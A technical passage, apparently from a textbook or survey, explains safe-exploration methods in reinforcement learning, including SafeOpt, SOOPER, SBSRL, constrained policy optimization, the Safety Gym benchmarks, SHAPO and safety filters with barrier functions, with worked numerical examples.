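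More tests on the near side could not show whether the function recovers by x = 5 or stays below the threshold. Sui and colleagues therefore measure SafeOpt against the best setting it can safely reach, which may be worse than the best safe setting overall. With one parameter, the user can get past the gap only by supplying a starting point on the far side. With two or more, there may also be a safe route around it.

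Expansion can stop even where every setting is safe. If neighbouring settings are 0.1 apart and L is 2, a setting needs a lower bound at least 0.2 above the threshold to certify its neighbour. A long stretch of settings that only just meet the threshold would therefore stop expansion as effectively as a stretch of unsafe ones.

### Thirty tests on a quadrotor

Berkenkamp and colleagues used a modified SafeOpt to tune the controller that moves a small commercial quadrotor, a Parrot AR.Drone 2.0, along one horizontal direction:

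u = k₁(p − r) + k₂ṗ

Here p is the position, r is the target position, ṗ is the speed, and u is the target pitch angle that the controller outputs. The manufacturer's software converted this angle into motor commands. Berkenkamp and colleagues had no model of that software or of the delays in the system, so they could not calculate the best gains k₁ and k₂.

In each 5-second test, the quadrotor had to move 1 metre. The score penalized position error, motion, tilt and control effort. The threshold had to be lower than the starting controller's score to leave a margin for certifying neighbouring controllers as safe.

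The threshold is only a proxy for safety. An unstable controller normally scores badly if the test is long enough, but a target-tracking score doesn't measure, for example, how close the quadrotor came to a wall. A follow-up paper, *Bayesian Optimization with Safety Constraints* (2016), extended SafeOpt to several constraints at once, so an engineer can set limits on other quantities as well as on performance.

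Berkenkamp and colleagues also dropped the slope limit L, which they regarded as one more parameter to tune. Their version treats a setting as safe if its own lower bound meets the threshold, so only the kernel provides information about smoothness. They chose a kernel that allowed performance to change greatly when a gain changed by 0.05 to 0.1.

The algorithm could choose among 10,000 pairs of gains between −0.6 and 0.1, including positive gains that were certain to cause a crash. It started from a poor but stable controller with both gains at −0.4. The first few tests stayed very close to these gains, later ones spread out to enlarge the safe region, and the last ones refined the best gains. After 30 tests, the quadrotor moved to its target faster and more smoothly, and no test had fallen below the threshold. Ordinary Bayesian optimization would have begun with both gains at 0.1, which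 makes the quadrotor unstable.

Thirty safe tests are weak evidence of a low failure rate. If each test had the same independent risk of failure, we could conclude with 95 percent confidence only that the risk was below about 10 percent. The comparison with the ordinary method is more persuasive because that method's first choice would have failed.

### When performance changes faster than assumed

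Suppose the user in the earlier example assumes a maximum slope of 2, but performance can actually fall by 4 per unit. At a distance of 1.25, performance may then be as low as 2.5 − 5 = −2.5, far below the threshold. Only settings within 0.625 are certain to be safe, half the distance that SafeOpt would certify. The user may not discover the error until a test fails. SafeOpt also cannot interrupt a test, whereas Fisac and colleagues' quadrotor could switch to its fallback policy in mid-flight when the measurements stopped matching the model.

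Overestimating the slope causes no unsafe tests, but it slows the search and can stop it early. If the user assumes a slope of 4 when the true maximum is 2, SafeOpt certifies only settings within 0.625, so covering the same range takes more tests. If neighbouring settings are 0.1 apart, a setting's lower bound must be 0.4 above the threshold, instead of 0.2, to certify its neighbour. SafeOpt may then never reach good settings that it could have certified with the correct slope.

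*Information-Theoretic Safe Exploration with Gaussian Processes* criticizes most methods of this type for adding a critical parameter when they exploit smoothness, and proposes choosing tests directly from the Gaussian process. Even without a slope limit, the kernel must still be right. If it treats distant settings as more closely related than they are, the model will be too confident about settings it has never tested. Berkenkamp and colleagues suggest erring on the side of assuming that the function varies quickly and widely, which requires more experiments. Neither they nor Sui and colleagues measured how often SafeOpt breaks the threshold when the kernel is deliberately wrong, so their results do not show how much error it can tolerate.

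### From separate tests to sequences of actions

SafeOpt assumes that one test does not affect the next. When a robot learns step by step, each action changes its state and therefore what it can safely do afterwards. The robot has to reach any new state through safe ones and must not get trapped there.

Turchetta and colleagues (2016) studied safe exploration in problems with a finite set of states. Vignola, Lee and colleagues (2026) write in *Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning* that such methods offer strong guarantees but scale poorly to continuous problems. Berkenkamp, Turchetta and colleagues (2017) extended the approach to continuous states using Lyapunov stability. A Lyapunov function resembles energy. If the controller makes it fall at every step, the system cannot leave the region where it started. Wendl, As and colleagues (2026) note in *Safe Exploration via Policy Priors*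 that this method requires manually resetting the system at every time step and using a grid of states to compute the safe region. SafeOpt also searches a grid, which limits it to a few parameters.

Wendl et al. and Vignola et al. both avoid the grid by learning a model of the dynamics and training a policy inside it. They treat the task as a CMDP and aim to keep the policy's expected total cost within the limit in every training episode, which is still a soft requirement. Their methods also require the system to return to a starting state after each episode.

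### Falling back on a conservative policy

Wendl and colleagues call their method SOOPER. It starts with a cautious policy, trained in a simulator or on recorded data, which serves as the fallback policy. Before the learner takes an action aₜ in state sₜ, SOOPER checks whether:

(cost so far) + γᵗ·Q(sₜ, aₜ) < d

Q is a pessimistic estimate of the further cost if the agent takes this action and then follows the fallback policy. It adds a penalty where the learned model is uncertain. Suppose the limit d is 10, the cost so far is 4, and there is no discounting. If an action's estimated further cost is 5, the total is 9 and the agent may take it. If the estimate is 7, the total is 11, so the check acts like a safety filter and hands control to the fallback policy.

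The learner can try risky behaviour inside the learned model. A simulated episode ends as soon as the fallback policy would have taken over, and the learner receives a pessimistic estimate of the fallback policy's return. The learner can therefore get a higher return by finding a better route that does not trigger the fallback policy. It also receives a bonus for visiting uncertain states, much as SafeOpt tests settings that might enlarge its safe region. Data from those states reduce the added penalty for uncertainty, so the fallback policy intervenes less often later.

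Wendl and colleagues proved that, with high probability, the expected cost stays within the limit in every episode and the policy approaches the best safe one. The proof requires a model whose uncertainty intervals contain the true dynamics, known limits on how sharply the dynamics can vary, and a safe fallback policy. The last requirement is demanding because, for the policy to approach the optimum, the fallback policy must be at least as safe as the best policy from every state, including states that it would never visit on its own.

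In practice, SOOPER uses a group of neural networks and treats their disagreement as a measure of uncertainty. Nothing guarantees that the true dynamics lie within the range of their predictions, so the safety of this version has to be tested experimentally. Wendl and colleagues first trained the fallback policies in simulators with slightly wrong physics, then continued training under the correct physics in five simulated tasks. SOOPER's measured cost stayed within the limit throughout training on all five tasks. Each measurement was an average over 128 episodes, so some individual episodes may have exceeded the limit.

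Two further simulations tested parts of the design. In a navigation task, a hand-written fallback that only braked also kept the cost within the limit, but the agent learned more slowly than with a fallback policy trained on an easier version of the task. When Wendl and colleagues let simulated episodes continue after the fallback policy took over, the agent kept incurring high costs, because nothing in its training discouraged it from triggering the fallback policy.

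They also trained SOOPER on a real remote-controlled race car, which received 60 commands per second and had to reach a goal behind three tyres. The cost of hitting a tyre depended on the car's kinetic energy, so a gentle touch counted for much less than a crash at speed. Over five training runs, the average cost stayed within the limit, and the final policy earned about twice the reward of the fallback policy.

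### Checking a policy against many possible models

In their method, SBSRL, Vignola and colleagues draw possible versions of the dynamics from a Gaussian process and accept a policy only if its expected cost is low enough in all of them. If one version is close to the real dynamics, a policy that is safe in all of them should also be safe, or nearly safe, in reality. SBSRL lowers the cost limit slightly to allow for the difference between that version and the real dynamics. As data arrive, it clips each version to fit the model's current confidence bounds, which makes the test less conservative.

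To explore, SBSRL uses a second constraint that requires each policy to pass through states where the model is uncertain enough for the episode to be informative. If the policy with the highest predicted reward already does this, the constraint has no effect. When no safe policy can meet the constraint, the algorithm stops exploring and returns the best policy it has found.

With probability at least 1 − 2δ, every policy that SBSRL runs has an expected cost within the limit. This requires enough samples M for at least one to lie close to the true dynamics:

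M ≥ log δ / log(1 − exp(−n(B²/2 + φ)))

Here n is the number of state variables, B limits how far the true dynamics can differ from the initial model, and φ grows as the required closeness becomes stricter. If B²/2 + φ is 5 and δ is 0.05, the formula requires about 66,000 samples for a system with two state variables and about 1.5 billion for one with four. Vignola and colleagues used 30 samples in their Gaussian-process experiments. They acknowledge that the formula can require many samples and report that far fewer were enough in practice.

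A similar limit on disconnected regions applies to SBSRL. It is guaranteed to come close to the best policy only among those that a continuous path of safe policies connects to the initial ones. For example, a car that passes to the left of a tyre cannot gradually shift its route to the right without hitting the tyre. To switch sides safely, the learner would need to go through policies that stop the car in front of the tyre.

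Vignola and colleagues compared three ways of sampling the dynamics on two simulated tasks, swinging up a pendulum and swinging up a pole on a moving cart. They recorded no violations on the pendulum. On the cart, one sampling method had an average maximum violation of 0.025 over five runs, against a limit of 1.5. The reported spread implies that only one run exceeded the limit, by about 0.13. The other two methods produced no violations. For their main simulations, they chose a faster sampling method that their proof does not cover, and it also produced no violations. A version that checked each policy only against the model's average prediction exceeded the limit on both tasks, which is good evidence that accounting for uncertainty prevented violations.

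For larger problems, Vignola and colleagues replaced the Gaussian process with five neural networks. They describe this version as a heuristic that the proofs do not cover. It stayed within the cost limit in all 25 training runs on each of five simulated tasks.

Vignola and colleagues then tested SBSRL on a race car like the one Wendl and colleagues had used. They collected 25,000 time steps of driving with a safe but mediocre policy, then trained for 75 episodes in each of three runs. SBSRL improved on the initial policy's reward and kept the measured cost within the limit, while a version that used only the average prediction had higher costs. They set the limit high enough to allow light contact with the tyres.

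## Constrained policy optimization and the Safety Gym benchmark

The race-car methods of Wendl, Vignola and their colleagues learn a model of the dynamics and use it to evaluate a policy before running it. Standard constrained reinforcement learning algorithms do not use a model. The agent runs its current policy for some episodes, records the rewards and costs, and averages them to estimate the return J(π) and the expected cost C(π). A policy-gradient method, like the one that trained Fisac and colleagues' quadrotor, then raises the probability of actions that turned out better than average.

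The designer doesn't need equations of motion, a safe starting policy or a known safe region, so the same algorithm can train a wheeled robot or a walking one. However, the agent learns which behavior incurs a cost only by incurring it.

### Adjusting the price of cost

Lagrangian methods fold the cost limit d into a single objective:

L(π, λ) = J(π) − λ(C(π) − d)

Training changes the policy to raise L and changes the multiplier λ to lower it, without letting λ fall below zero. After each batch of episodes, the multiplier update is:

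λ ← max(0, λ + K(C(π) − d))

Here K is a step size. If the limit is 25, the average episode cost is 40 and K is 0.01, λ rises by 0.01 × (40 − 25) = 0.15. If the cost later drops to 20, λ falls by 0.05 at each update.

OpenAI's *Safety Gym* (2019), a post announcing the benchmark of that name, uses a self-driving car as an example. The multiplier is a fine for every collision, and the algorithm raises it until the car meets the collision rate the designer chose.

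A fixed penalty coefficient can be very hard to choose. In *Constrained Policy Optimization*, Achiam, Held and colleagues (2017) rewarded a simulated four-legged robot for running in a wide circle and penalized it for leaving a safe zone. With a coefficient of 1, the robot earned its reward but violated the safety constraint by a wide margin. With a coefficient of 5, it satisfied the constraint but never learned to earn any reward.

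### The multiplier as a feedback controller

An adjustable multiplier λ tends to overshoot. It keeps rising while the cost exceeds the limit of 25, even if the cost is already falling, so it peaks when the cost reaches the limit. The penalty then pushes the cost well below the limit. As λ slowly shrinks, the agent takes more risks again, and the cost may pass the limit long before λ has recovered.

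Stooke, Achiam and Abbeel (2020), in *Responsive Safety in Reinforcement Learning by PID Lagrangian Methods*, recognized this pattern from control engineering. The usual update adds up past errors, so it is an integral controller, and a badly tuned integral controller oscillates in this way. They saw oscillations or overshoot that settled slowly in most of the simulated robot tasks they tried.

Changing the multiplier's step size is only a partial fix. Proofs that Lagrangian methods converge have relied on a multiplier that changes more slowly than the policy, so the agent may run many policies that break the limit before the penalty takes full effect. A large step size eliminated the oscillations, but the multiplier swung between extremes and the agent earned less reward.

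Stooke and colleagues replaced the update with a PID (proportional-integral-derivative) controller, one of the most widely used designs in engineering:

λ = max(0, K_P·Δ + K_I·I + K_D·∂)

Δ is the current excess over the limit, I is the running sum of past excesses (never below zero), and ∂ is the latest increase in cost, or zero if the cost fell. Setting K_P and K_D to zero recovers the ordinary method.

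Suppose K_I is 0.01, K_P is 0.05 and K_D is zero. The cost is 40 and the running sum has reached 100, so λ is 1 + 0.75 = 1.75. If the next batch has a cost of 20, the sum falls to 95 and Δ becomes −5, so λ drops to 0.95 − 0.25 = 0.70. With the integral term alone, λ would have fallen only from 1.00 to 0.95. A positive K_D would add a derivative term, which raises the penalty when the cost climbs quickly, even if it hasn't reached the limit yet.

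The same effect appears in the mathematics. Let x be the policy's weights and g(x) the excess over the limit. For gradual updates with a proportional term, the weights obey:

ẍ + (A + β∇g∇gᵀ)ẋ + α·g·∇g = 0

This is the equation of a mass on a spring. The last term pulls the weights back towards the limit with a strength set by the integral gain α, and the matrix in front of ẋ acts as friction. Without the proportional gain β, the only friction comes from A, which depends on the curvature of the reward and cost and may be weak. The term with β can only increase the friction, and it vanishes when the weights stop moving, so the system still settles at the same solution.

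In experiments on four tasks, proportional control reduced total violations during training over a wide range of step sizes, while the return stayed relatively high. Derivative control also removed the remaining overshoot in the example Stooke and colleagues show. But a controller only holds the cost near the limit the designer sets. In some of these tests, the limit was 200 in episodes of 1,000 steps, which allows one unsafe step in five.

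The size of the benefit is also uncertain. *Saute RL* (2022) reports no significant difference between the PID version and an ordinary Lagrangian method on its own tasks, even after considerable tuning. The improvement may depend on how badly the ordinary multiplier oscillates on a given task.

### Predicting the cost of the next policy

A feedback controller reacts to costs that the agent has already incurred. Achiam and colleagues wanted to reject a costly policy before the agent ran it. Their algorithm, Constrained Policy Optimization (CPO), estimates the cost of a proposed policy π from data that the current policy π_k collected, and requires:

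C(π_k) + E[ A_C(s, a) ] / (1 − γ) ≤ d

The left-hand side is the surrogate cost. The expectation is over states s visited by the current policy and actions a chosen by the proposed one. The cost advantage A_C(s, a) is how much more total cost follows from action a in state s than from the current policy's average choice there.

Suppose a robot passes one fork per episode. The left route costs 10 and the right route 50, and the current policy goes right a quarter of the time, for an expected cost of 20. If a proposed policy goes right 35 percent of the time, the surrogate correctly predicts a cost of 24, within a limit of 25. (The example ignores discounting.)

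Suppose the proposed policy also behaves differently further along the right route, which raises the cost there from 50 to 54. The surrogate weights this increase by the old policy's 25 percent chance of going right and predicts a total of 25. But the new policy goes right 35 percent of the time, so the real cost is 0.65 × 10 + 0.35 × 54 = 25.4, which breaks the limit. The error arises because the surrogate uses the states that the old policy visited, and it grows as the two policies diverge.

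CPO therefore allows only small changes. It measures the difference between the two policies' action probabilities with the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero when they are identical, and keeps the average divergence over the visited states below a radius δ. The policies within that radius form the trust region.

A neural-network policy has too many weights for an exact solution, so CPO treats the reward and the surrogate cost as linear near the current weights and the divergence as quadratic. It solves this simpler problem, then shortens the proposed step if it breaks a constraint when checked against the sampled data. CPO computes the multiplier from scratch at every update, so no penalty builds up from earlier violations. If approximation errors have pushed the policy so far over the limit that no permitted step can satisfy the constraint, CPO ignores the reward and takes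 a step to reduce the cost.

Achiam and colleagues added a safety margin to the cost function, which otherwise counted only actual violations. They trained a model to estimate the probability of entering an unsafe state within a fixed time and added this probability to the cost.

"Constrained Policy Optimization" compares CPO with a Lagrangian method on two simulated tasks, running in a circle and collecting apples while avoiding bombs. CPO kept the cost close to the limit, while the Lagrangian method often over- or undercorrected. With the Lagrangian method, the four-legged robot on the circle task roughly met its limit until about iteration 350, when it learned to run and its cost rose faster than the multiplier could adjust. Starting with a multiplier of 1,000 prevented violations in the simplest tasks but could greatly reduce the return.

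### How much the guarantee allows

Achiam and colleagues proved a limit on how far one CPO update can overshoot:

C(π_{k+1}) ≤ d + √(2δ)·γ·ε / (1 − γ)²

Here ε is the largest absolute value, across all states, of the new policy's average cost advantage. The factor (1 − γ)² appears because a small change in behaviour can alter the states visited long afterwards, and each of those states can add to the cost.

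With plausible settings, the bound permits almost anything. For δ = 0.01, γ = 0.99 and ε = 0.1, the allowed excess is:

0.1414 × 0.99 × 0.1 / 0.0001 ≈ 140

If the cost at each step is at most 1 and the discount factor is 0.99, the largest possible discounted cost is 1/(1 − 0.99) = 100. A policy that acted unsafely at every step would still satisfy the bound.

A shorter horizon makes the bound more informative. With γ = 0.9 and the other values unchanged, the allowed excess is about 1.3, out of a possible total of 10. A smaller trust region also tightens the bound, but with γ = 0.99 and ε = 0.1, δ would have to be about 20,000 times smaller to hold the excess to 1. In practice, ε shrinks as the two policies become more alike, so δ would not have to shrink that much.

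Achiam and colleagues also derived an update that does satisfy the limit at every step, provided that the first policy satisfies it. This update subtracts a penalty for any difference between the old and new policies. They did not use it because, for discount factors close to 1, the penalty is so steep that the policy would hardly change. The practical algorithm therefore has a much weaker guarantee than the theory behind it. Even that guarantee assumes an exact solution of the surrogate problem, so the algorithm's safety in practice has to be measured.

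### Safety Gym

In 2019, researchers had no standard way to make that measurement. *Benchmarking Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Ray, Achiam and Amodei, 2019) introduced Safety Gym, a set of simulated tasks in which a robot must work in a cluttered space. Point is a simple robot that turns and drives on a flat plane, Car has two independently driven wheels, and Doggo walks on four legs. Depending on the task, the robot must reach a series of goals, press a series of buttons, or push a box to a series of goals.

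The clutter includes hazardous areas on the floor, fragile vases, fixed pillars, wrong buttons, and moving objects called gremlins. The simulator rearranges the layout at the start of every episode, so an agent can't succeed by memorizing a route. Combining the robots, the tasks and two levels of clutter gives 18 constrained environments.

An episode lasts 1,000 steps, and each step with an unsafe interaction has a cost of 1. Ray and colleagues set the cost limit at 25, which allows an average of up to 25 unsafe steps per episode. They trained Point and Car for 10 million steps and Doggo for 100 million, and ran each experiment three times.

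They tested CPO and two popular algorithms that ignore cost, trust region policy optimization (TRPO) and proximal policy optimization (PPO), along with Lagrangian versions of TRPO and PPO. The table averages the results over all 18 environments and scales them so that PPO scores 1. Excess cost is the amount by which the final policy's cost exceeds the limit, and cost rate is the average cost per step over all of training.

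| Algorithm | Return | Excess cost | Cost rate in training |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| TRPO | 1.09 | 1.13 | 1.00 |
| CPO | 0.78 | 0.59 | 0.65 |
| PPO-Lagrangian | 0.24 | 0.03 | 0.25 |
| TRPO-Lagrangian | 0.33 | 0.02 | 0.27 |

The Lagrangian methods came close to the limit, while CPO exceeded it in nearly every environment. Achiam and colleagues had found the opposite two years earlier. Ray and colleagues attributed CPO's results to approximation errors and inferred that the new environments were harder. They had also left out the learned prediction of danger, but this probably explains only part of the difference, because CPO had nearly met its limits without it in 2017.

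With safety constraints, the Lagrangian agents earned only a quarter to a third of PPO's return, and on Doggo they earned almost nothing (0 for PPO-Lagrangian and 0.05 for TRPO-Lagrangian). Doggo learned to walk with unconstrained algorithms, and the Lagrangian methods found useful policies for the simpler robots, but Doggo did not learn to walk safely with either Lagrangian method. A robot can easily meet a cost limit while achieving nothing, so a low cost means little unless the return is also reasonable. Ray and colleagues tuned the algorithms by hand and warned that better settings might improve the scores.

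### The argument for constraints

Ray and colleagues proposed constrained reinforcement learning as the main formalism for safe exploration. They started from safety engineering, which identifies hazards and keeps a system away from them. They pointed out that a fixed penalty is hard to choose, and that even one that produces a safe final policy doesn't keep the agent within the limit while it learns.

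They also argued that once a system is safe enough, reducing cost further brings little benefit, and that a limit expresses this but a penalty does not. They added that a cost function can carry over from one job to another. For example, a rule against hitting people applies when assembling different products, even though a reward for assembling one is little help in learning to assemble another.

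Critics object that the designer still has to write the cost function. If it omits a hazard, the agent has no reason to avoid that hazard, so the difficulty of specifying what people want may only move from the reward to the cost. Ray and colleagues replied that an algorithm can learn costs from human data just as it can learn rewards, and conjectured that separate "do"s and "don't"s would be easier to learn. Their experiments did not test this, because the designers wrote the rules for every cost in Safety Gym.

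Ray and colleagues' argument supports keeping cost separate from reward much better than it supports limiting average cost, because a limit on expected cost can still permit rare disasters. They acknowledged other options, including limits on the probability of a high total cost, the average of the worst outcomes, or the cost in each state, but their benchmark experiments limited the expected total cost.

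"Benchmarking Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning," which introduced Safety Gym, uses cost rate to measure safety during training. This was an important addition because cost rate counts every unsafe step, including those within the limit. But it can hide instability because, as the paper acknowledges, a run with large swings in cost can have the same rate as a steady one.

### Later benchmarks and results

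Safety Gym became one of the most popular public benchmarks in the field, according to *Trustworthy Reinforcement Learning Against Intrinsic Vulnerabilities* (2022), and others soon extended the idea. Bullet Safety Gym moved it to a different physics engine and added robots and tasks. *safe-control-gym* (Yuan, Hall and colleagues, 2021) can also supply the equations of motion and inject repeatable disturbances, so researchers can compare control engineers' methods with reinforcement learning on the same task. *Safety-Gymnasium* (Ji, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) is a unified benchmark for safe reinforcement learning that researchers have since used to train agents behind safety filters.

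Adding benchmarks did not always improve how safety during training was measured. *Revisiting Safe Exploration in Safe Reinforcement learning* (2024) observes that many comparisons measure only the final policy's return and cost.

CPO remains a starting point for research, and *Cantelli Constrained Policy Optimization* (2026) still builds on its trust region and surrogates. Sauté RL instead adds the remaining cost budget to the state that the agent observes. This lets the agent act more cautiously when little budget is left, which a policy that ignores past costs cannot do.

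*Saute RL* compares methods on a task in which a car drives to a goal. In this table, a 99th percentile of 73 means that 1 episode in 100 had a cost of at least 73. The CVaR (conditional value at risk) method limits the average cost of the worst episodes instead of the average over all episodes.

| Method | Task score | Mean cost | 90th percentile | 99th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No constraint | 2.96 | 19.88 | 52 | 68 |
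| CPO | 2.91 | 16.75 | 53 | 73 |
| TRPO-Lagrangian | 2.91 | 16.65 | 51 | 64 |
| PID Lagrangian | 2.91 | 13.72 | 48 | 83 |
| CVaR Lagrangian | 2.72 | 1.02 | 0 | 39 |
| Sauté RL | 2.81 | 0.22 | 0 | 0 |

Mean cost can hide bad episodes. The PID method had a lower mean cost than CPO and the ordinary Lagrangian method, but the highest 99th percentile cost of all the methods. Sauté RL's result was excellent, but it also had some bad episodes. At most 1 in 100 of its episodes had any cost, and its overall mean was 0.22, so those episodes had a mean cost of at least 22.

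### Violations during learning and a more cautious update

The most serious objection to these methods is that agents violate the constraints freely while they learn. An agent that exactly met Safety Gym's limit throughout 10 million steps would still take 250,000 unsafe steps, and the Doggo robot, which trains for longer, would take 2.5 million. Ray and colleagues conceded that standard model-free methods without stored and reused past experience "must continually experience unsafe events in order to learn about them". They expected methods with a memory or a model to do better.

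In *SHAPO*, Mani, Pequignot and colleagues (2026) tried to reduce the damage without adding a model of the environment. They argue that safe exploration should minimize the total cost over all the policies run during training and avoid policies whose cost is low on average but occasionally very high. Early in training, the agent has little data about many situations, so an update that looks good may rest on unreliable estimates.

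SHAPO (Sharpness-Aware Policy Optimization) makes each policy update more pessimistic. It starts with the usual gradient of the objective with respect to the policy's weights. It then finds the small change to the weights that would worsen the policy fastest within a trust region of radius δ_down. It computes the gradient again at these worse weights and applies the result to the original weights. Each update therefore follows the direction that would help most if the policy were somewhat worse than it appears.

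Mani and colleagues show that this is equivalent to planning for an unlucky estimate of the weights. If the uncertainty follows a normal distribution based on n independent samples, the radius is:

δ_down = z² / (2n)

Here z is the number of standard deviations for the chosen level of pessimism. For the worst 5 percent of cases, z is −1.645, so 1,000 samples give a radius of about 0.00135. But successive steps in an episode are not independent, which makes n hard to estimate. In practice, Mani and colleagues tune the radius.

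In a simplified case, SHAPO's update changes the policy more after a rare accident than after a rare success of the same size. Suppose the policy draws its actions from a normal distribution, and one action lies 3 standard deviations from the mean. The ordinary gradient has size 30 whether the action turns out badly, with an advantage of −10, or well, with an advantage of +10. With δ_down = 0.005, SHAPO's gradient has size 39 for the bad outcome, so the policy moves away from the action faster. For the good outcome it has size 23, so the policy moves towards the action more slowly.

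Mani and colleagues added SHAPO to four existing algorithms, including CPO, the PID Lagrangian method and Sauté RL. They tested them on two Safety Gym tasks with a cost limit of 10 and on two walking tasks in which every fall counted as a violation. Over five training runs per setting, SHAPO improved safety, return or both. On the task in which the Point robot drives to a goal, Sauté RL already had the lowest cost rate, and SHAPO reduced it further without lowering the return. SHAPO also improved the PID method's combination of return and cost for every initial multiplier tested.

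On the two walking tasks, SHAPO also made high-cost episodes rarer. For the four-legged robot, it reduced the 95th-percentile cost, which the original algorithms did not do consistently. For the two-legged robot, the 95th percentile stayed close to one fall per episode, so at least 1 episode in 20 probably still ended in a fall. Mani and colleagues therefore reported an improvement at the 80th percentile instead.

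Further tests support the explanation of why the method works. Pessimism in the policy's updates reduced cost even with no change to the critic, the network that estimates future reward and cost. Applying a similar adjustment only to the critic did not make exploration safer and sometimes increased cost, because it treated overestimates and underestimates alike. Measuring the size of the perturbation by its effect on the policy's actions worked better than measuring it by the change in the weights.

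The comparison somewhat favours SHAPO, because Mani and colleagues tuned the two settings it adds but kept the original algorithms' settings fixed. On a physical robot, each tuning run would cause further constraint violations.

SHAPO also does not bound the number of accidents. An agent that met the limit of 10 exactly would take 100,000 unsafe steps over the 10 million training steps of a Safety Gym task. Training still begins with a random policy, and the update can amplify the evidence from an unsafe action only after the agent has taken it.

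## Reinforcement learning behind a safety filter

A safety filter can block an unsafe action before the agent takes it. Oh and colleagues proved that an agent learning behind an ideal filter can eventually perform as well as the best policy that never fails. Many researchers had believed that the agent would learn a worse policy because the filter limits what it can try.

### A decision process with no budget for failure

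The proof replaces the CMDP's cost limit with a stricter requirement. A safety-critical Markov decision process (SC-MDP) has the usual states, actions, transition probabilities and rewards, plus a failure set F, and the agent must solve:

maximize J(π) subject to Pr[ sₜ ∉ F for all t ] = 1

This rules out even the rare crashes that a CMDP permits.

Let Ω* be the largest safe set, which reachability analysis computes for small systems. An action is safe in state s if every state it could lead to lies in Ω*:

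A_safe(s) = { a : every possible next state lies in Ω* }

An action with any chance of leaving Ω*, the largest safe set, is unsafe, because no policy starting outside Ω* can be certain to avoid failure. If one could, the states it passes through would form a safe set, and adding them to Ω* would make a larger safe set, which contradicts the definition of Ω*.

A perfect filter φ maps each action a proposed in state s to a safe action and interferes as little as possible. If a is already safe, φ(s, a) = a. Otherwise, φ(s, a) is another action in A_safe(s).

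The filtered MDP treats this filter as part of the environment:

P_φ(s′ | s, a) = P(s′ | s, φ(s, a))

r_φ(s, a) = r(s, φ(s, a))

The agent proposes an action a in state s, the machine executes the filtered action φ(s, a), and the agent records a with the resulting reward and next state. The agent needs no information about the filter.

### A corridor that ends in a cliff

Consider a corridor of four cells with a cliff just beyond cell 4. The agent starts in cell 1 and can move left, stay or move right. A step that ends in cell 3 earns 1, a step that ends in cell 4 earns 2, and all other steps earn nothing. With a discount factor of 0.9, the best safe policy is to walk to cell 4 and stay there, which gives a return of:

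0.9 × 1 + 0.9² × 2 + 0.9³ × 2 + … = 17.1

Suppose the filter replaces a step over the cliff with staying put. With this filter, an agent that always proposes "right" also earns 17.1. In cell 4, proposing "right" and proposing "stay" have the same result, so training favours neither. The agent may never stop proposing the fatal step, even though the filtered policy is the best safe one.

The filter must therefore stay in place after training. Without it, this agent would walk off the cliff on its fourth step.

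### Why the theorem holds

Oh and colleagues proved that an agent trained behind a perfect safety filter never fails, that standard learning algorithms still converge, and that the resulting policy performs as well as the best safe policy.

Every episode starts in Ω*, and every action the filter lets through leads to another state in Ω*, so the system stays safe throughout training. This holds for any learning algorithm and any sequence of policies, however bad.

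Convergence follows because the filtered MDP is an ordinary MDP. The filter never changes, so the agent faces fixed transition probabilities and bounded rewards. An algorithm that converges on every such MDP also converges on this one, if it explores enough behind the filter. Q-learning, which stores an estimated return for each state and action in a table, has this guarantee. Algorithms that use large neural networks usually don't, so their convergence has to be tested experimentally.

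For optimality, compare the equations that define the best achievable return V from each state. In the filtered MDP, the agent can choose any action:

V(s) = max over all a of { r(s, φ(s, a)) + γ·E[V(s′)] }

Here s′ is the state that follows φ(s, a). In the SC-MDP, the agent can choose only safe actions:

V(s) = max over safe a of { r(s, a) + γ·E[V(s′)] }

The filter leaves safe actions unchanged and replaces unsafe actions with safe ones, so as a ranges over all actions, φ(s, a) ranges over exactly the safe ones. The two equations are therefore the same, and they have only one solution. If a policy's return is within ε of the best in the filtered MDP, then the filtered policy's return is within ε of the best safe policy's.

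The comparison is only with policies that never fail. A policy allowed to take a small risk could earn more reward, for instance by driving faster on a road where a crash is unlikely but possible.

### The price of an over-cautious filter

Suppose the designer of the corridor's filter adds an extra margin by also forbidding cell 4. Training is still safe and still converges, but the agent's best option is now to stay in cell 3, for a return of 9 instead of 17.1. More training cannot recover the difference, because the filter never lets the agent into cell 4.

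For a related method with rewards between 0 and 1, Wagener, Boots and Cheng (2021), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Advantage-Based Intervention*, derived a limit on this kind of loss:

loss ≤ 2P / (1 − γ) + ε

Here P is the probability that the best policy would trigger an intervention, and ε is the error left by imperfect training. If γ is 0.9, the largest possible return is 10. When P is 1 percent, interventions reduce the return by at most 0.2. When P is close to 1, the limit on this reduction is about 20, which exceeds the largest possible return, so the formula guarantees nothing.

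Their method, SAILR, also removes the need to keep the filter after training. When the agent proposes a dangerous action, a backup policy takes over, but the agent's training data record only that the episode ended with a reward of −1. In the corridor, the agent would learn to stop proposing "right" in cell 4. Wagener and colleagues proved that if training finds a nearly optimal solution, the finished policy is about as safe without the filter as the backup policy. In simulated robot tasks, SAILR had a small fraction of the unsafe training episodes of standard constrained methods.

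### Control barrier functions

The theorem takes the filter as given. One common way to build a filter uses a control barrier function h, which is zero or positive inside a known safe set and negative outside it. Cheng, Orosz and colleagues (2019), in *End-to-End Safe Reinforcement Learning through Barrier Functions for Safety-Critical Continuous Control Tasks*, required every step to satisfy:

h(sₜ₊₁) ≥ (1 − η)·h(sₜ)

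The designer chooses η between 0 and 1. If η is 0.2, h can lose at most a fifth of its value in one step, so the system slows down as it approaches the boundary and never crosses it.

At each step, the filter looks for the smallest correction a to the learner's proposal u:

minimize |a| + K·ε subject to h(predicted next state) − m ≥ (1 − η)·h(sₜ) − ε

The prediction assumes that the system executes u + a, within the limits of its motors. The margin m allows for errors in the model, which Cheng and colleagues estimated with a Gaussian process. The variable ε permits a small violation of the condition, and K is so large (10¹², for example) that the filter uses ε only when no available action can satisfy the condition. This optimization problem is a quadratic program, which a computer can solve quickly enough to repeat at every step.

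Suppose a slow robot's distance from a wall, h, is 10 m, η is 0.2, and the model may be wrong by 0.5 m. The distance must stay at or above 8 m, so, allowing for the model error, the robot may move at most 1.5 m toward the wall. If the learner proposes 4 m, the filter corrects this by −2.5 m. If it proposes 1 m, the filter changes nothing.

Distance works as a barrier function here because the robot can stop at once. For a fast car with weak brakes, even the filter's largest correction could be too small, so h must account for speed, as the safety value function V does. Cheng and colleagues assumed the designer already has a valid barrier function, and acknowledged that computing its safe set is difficult.

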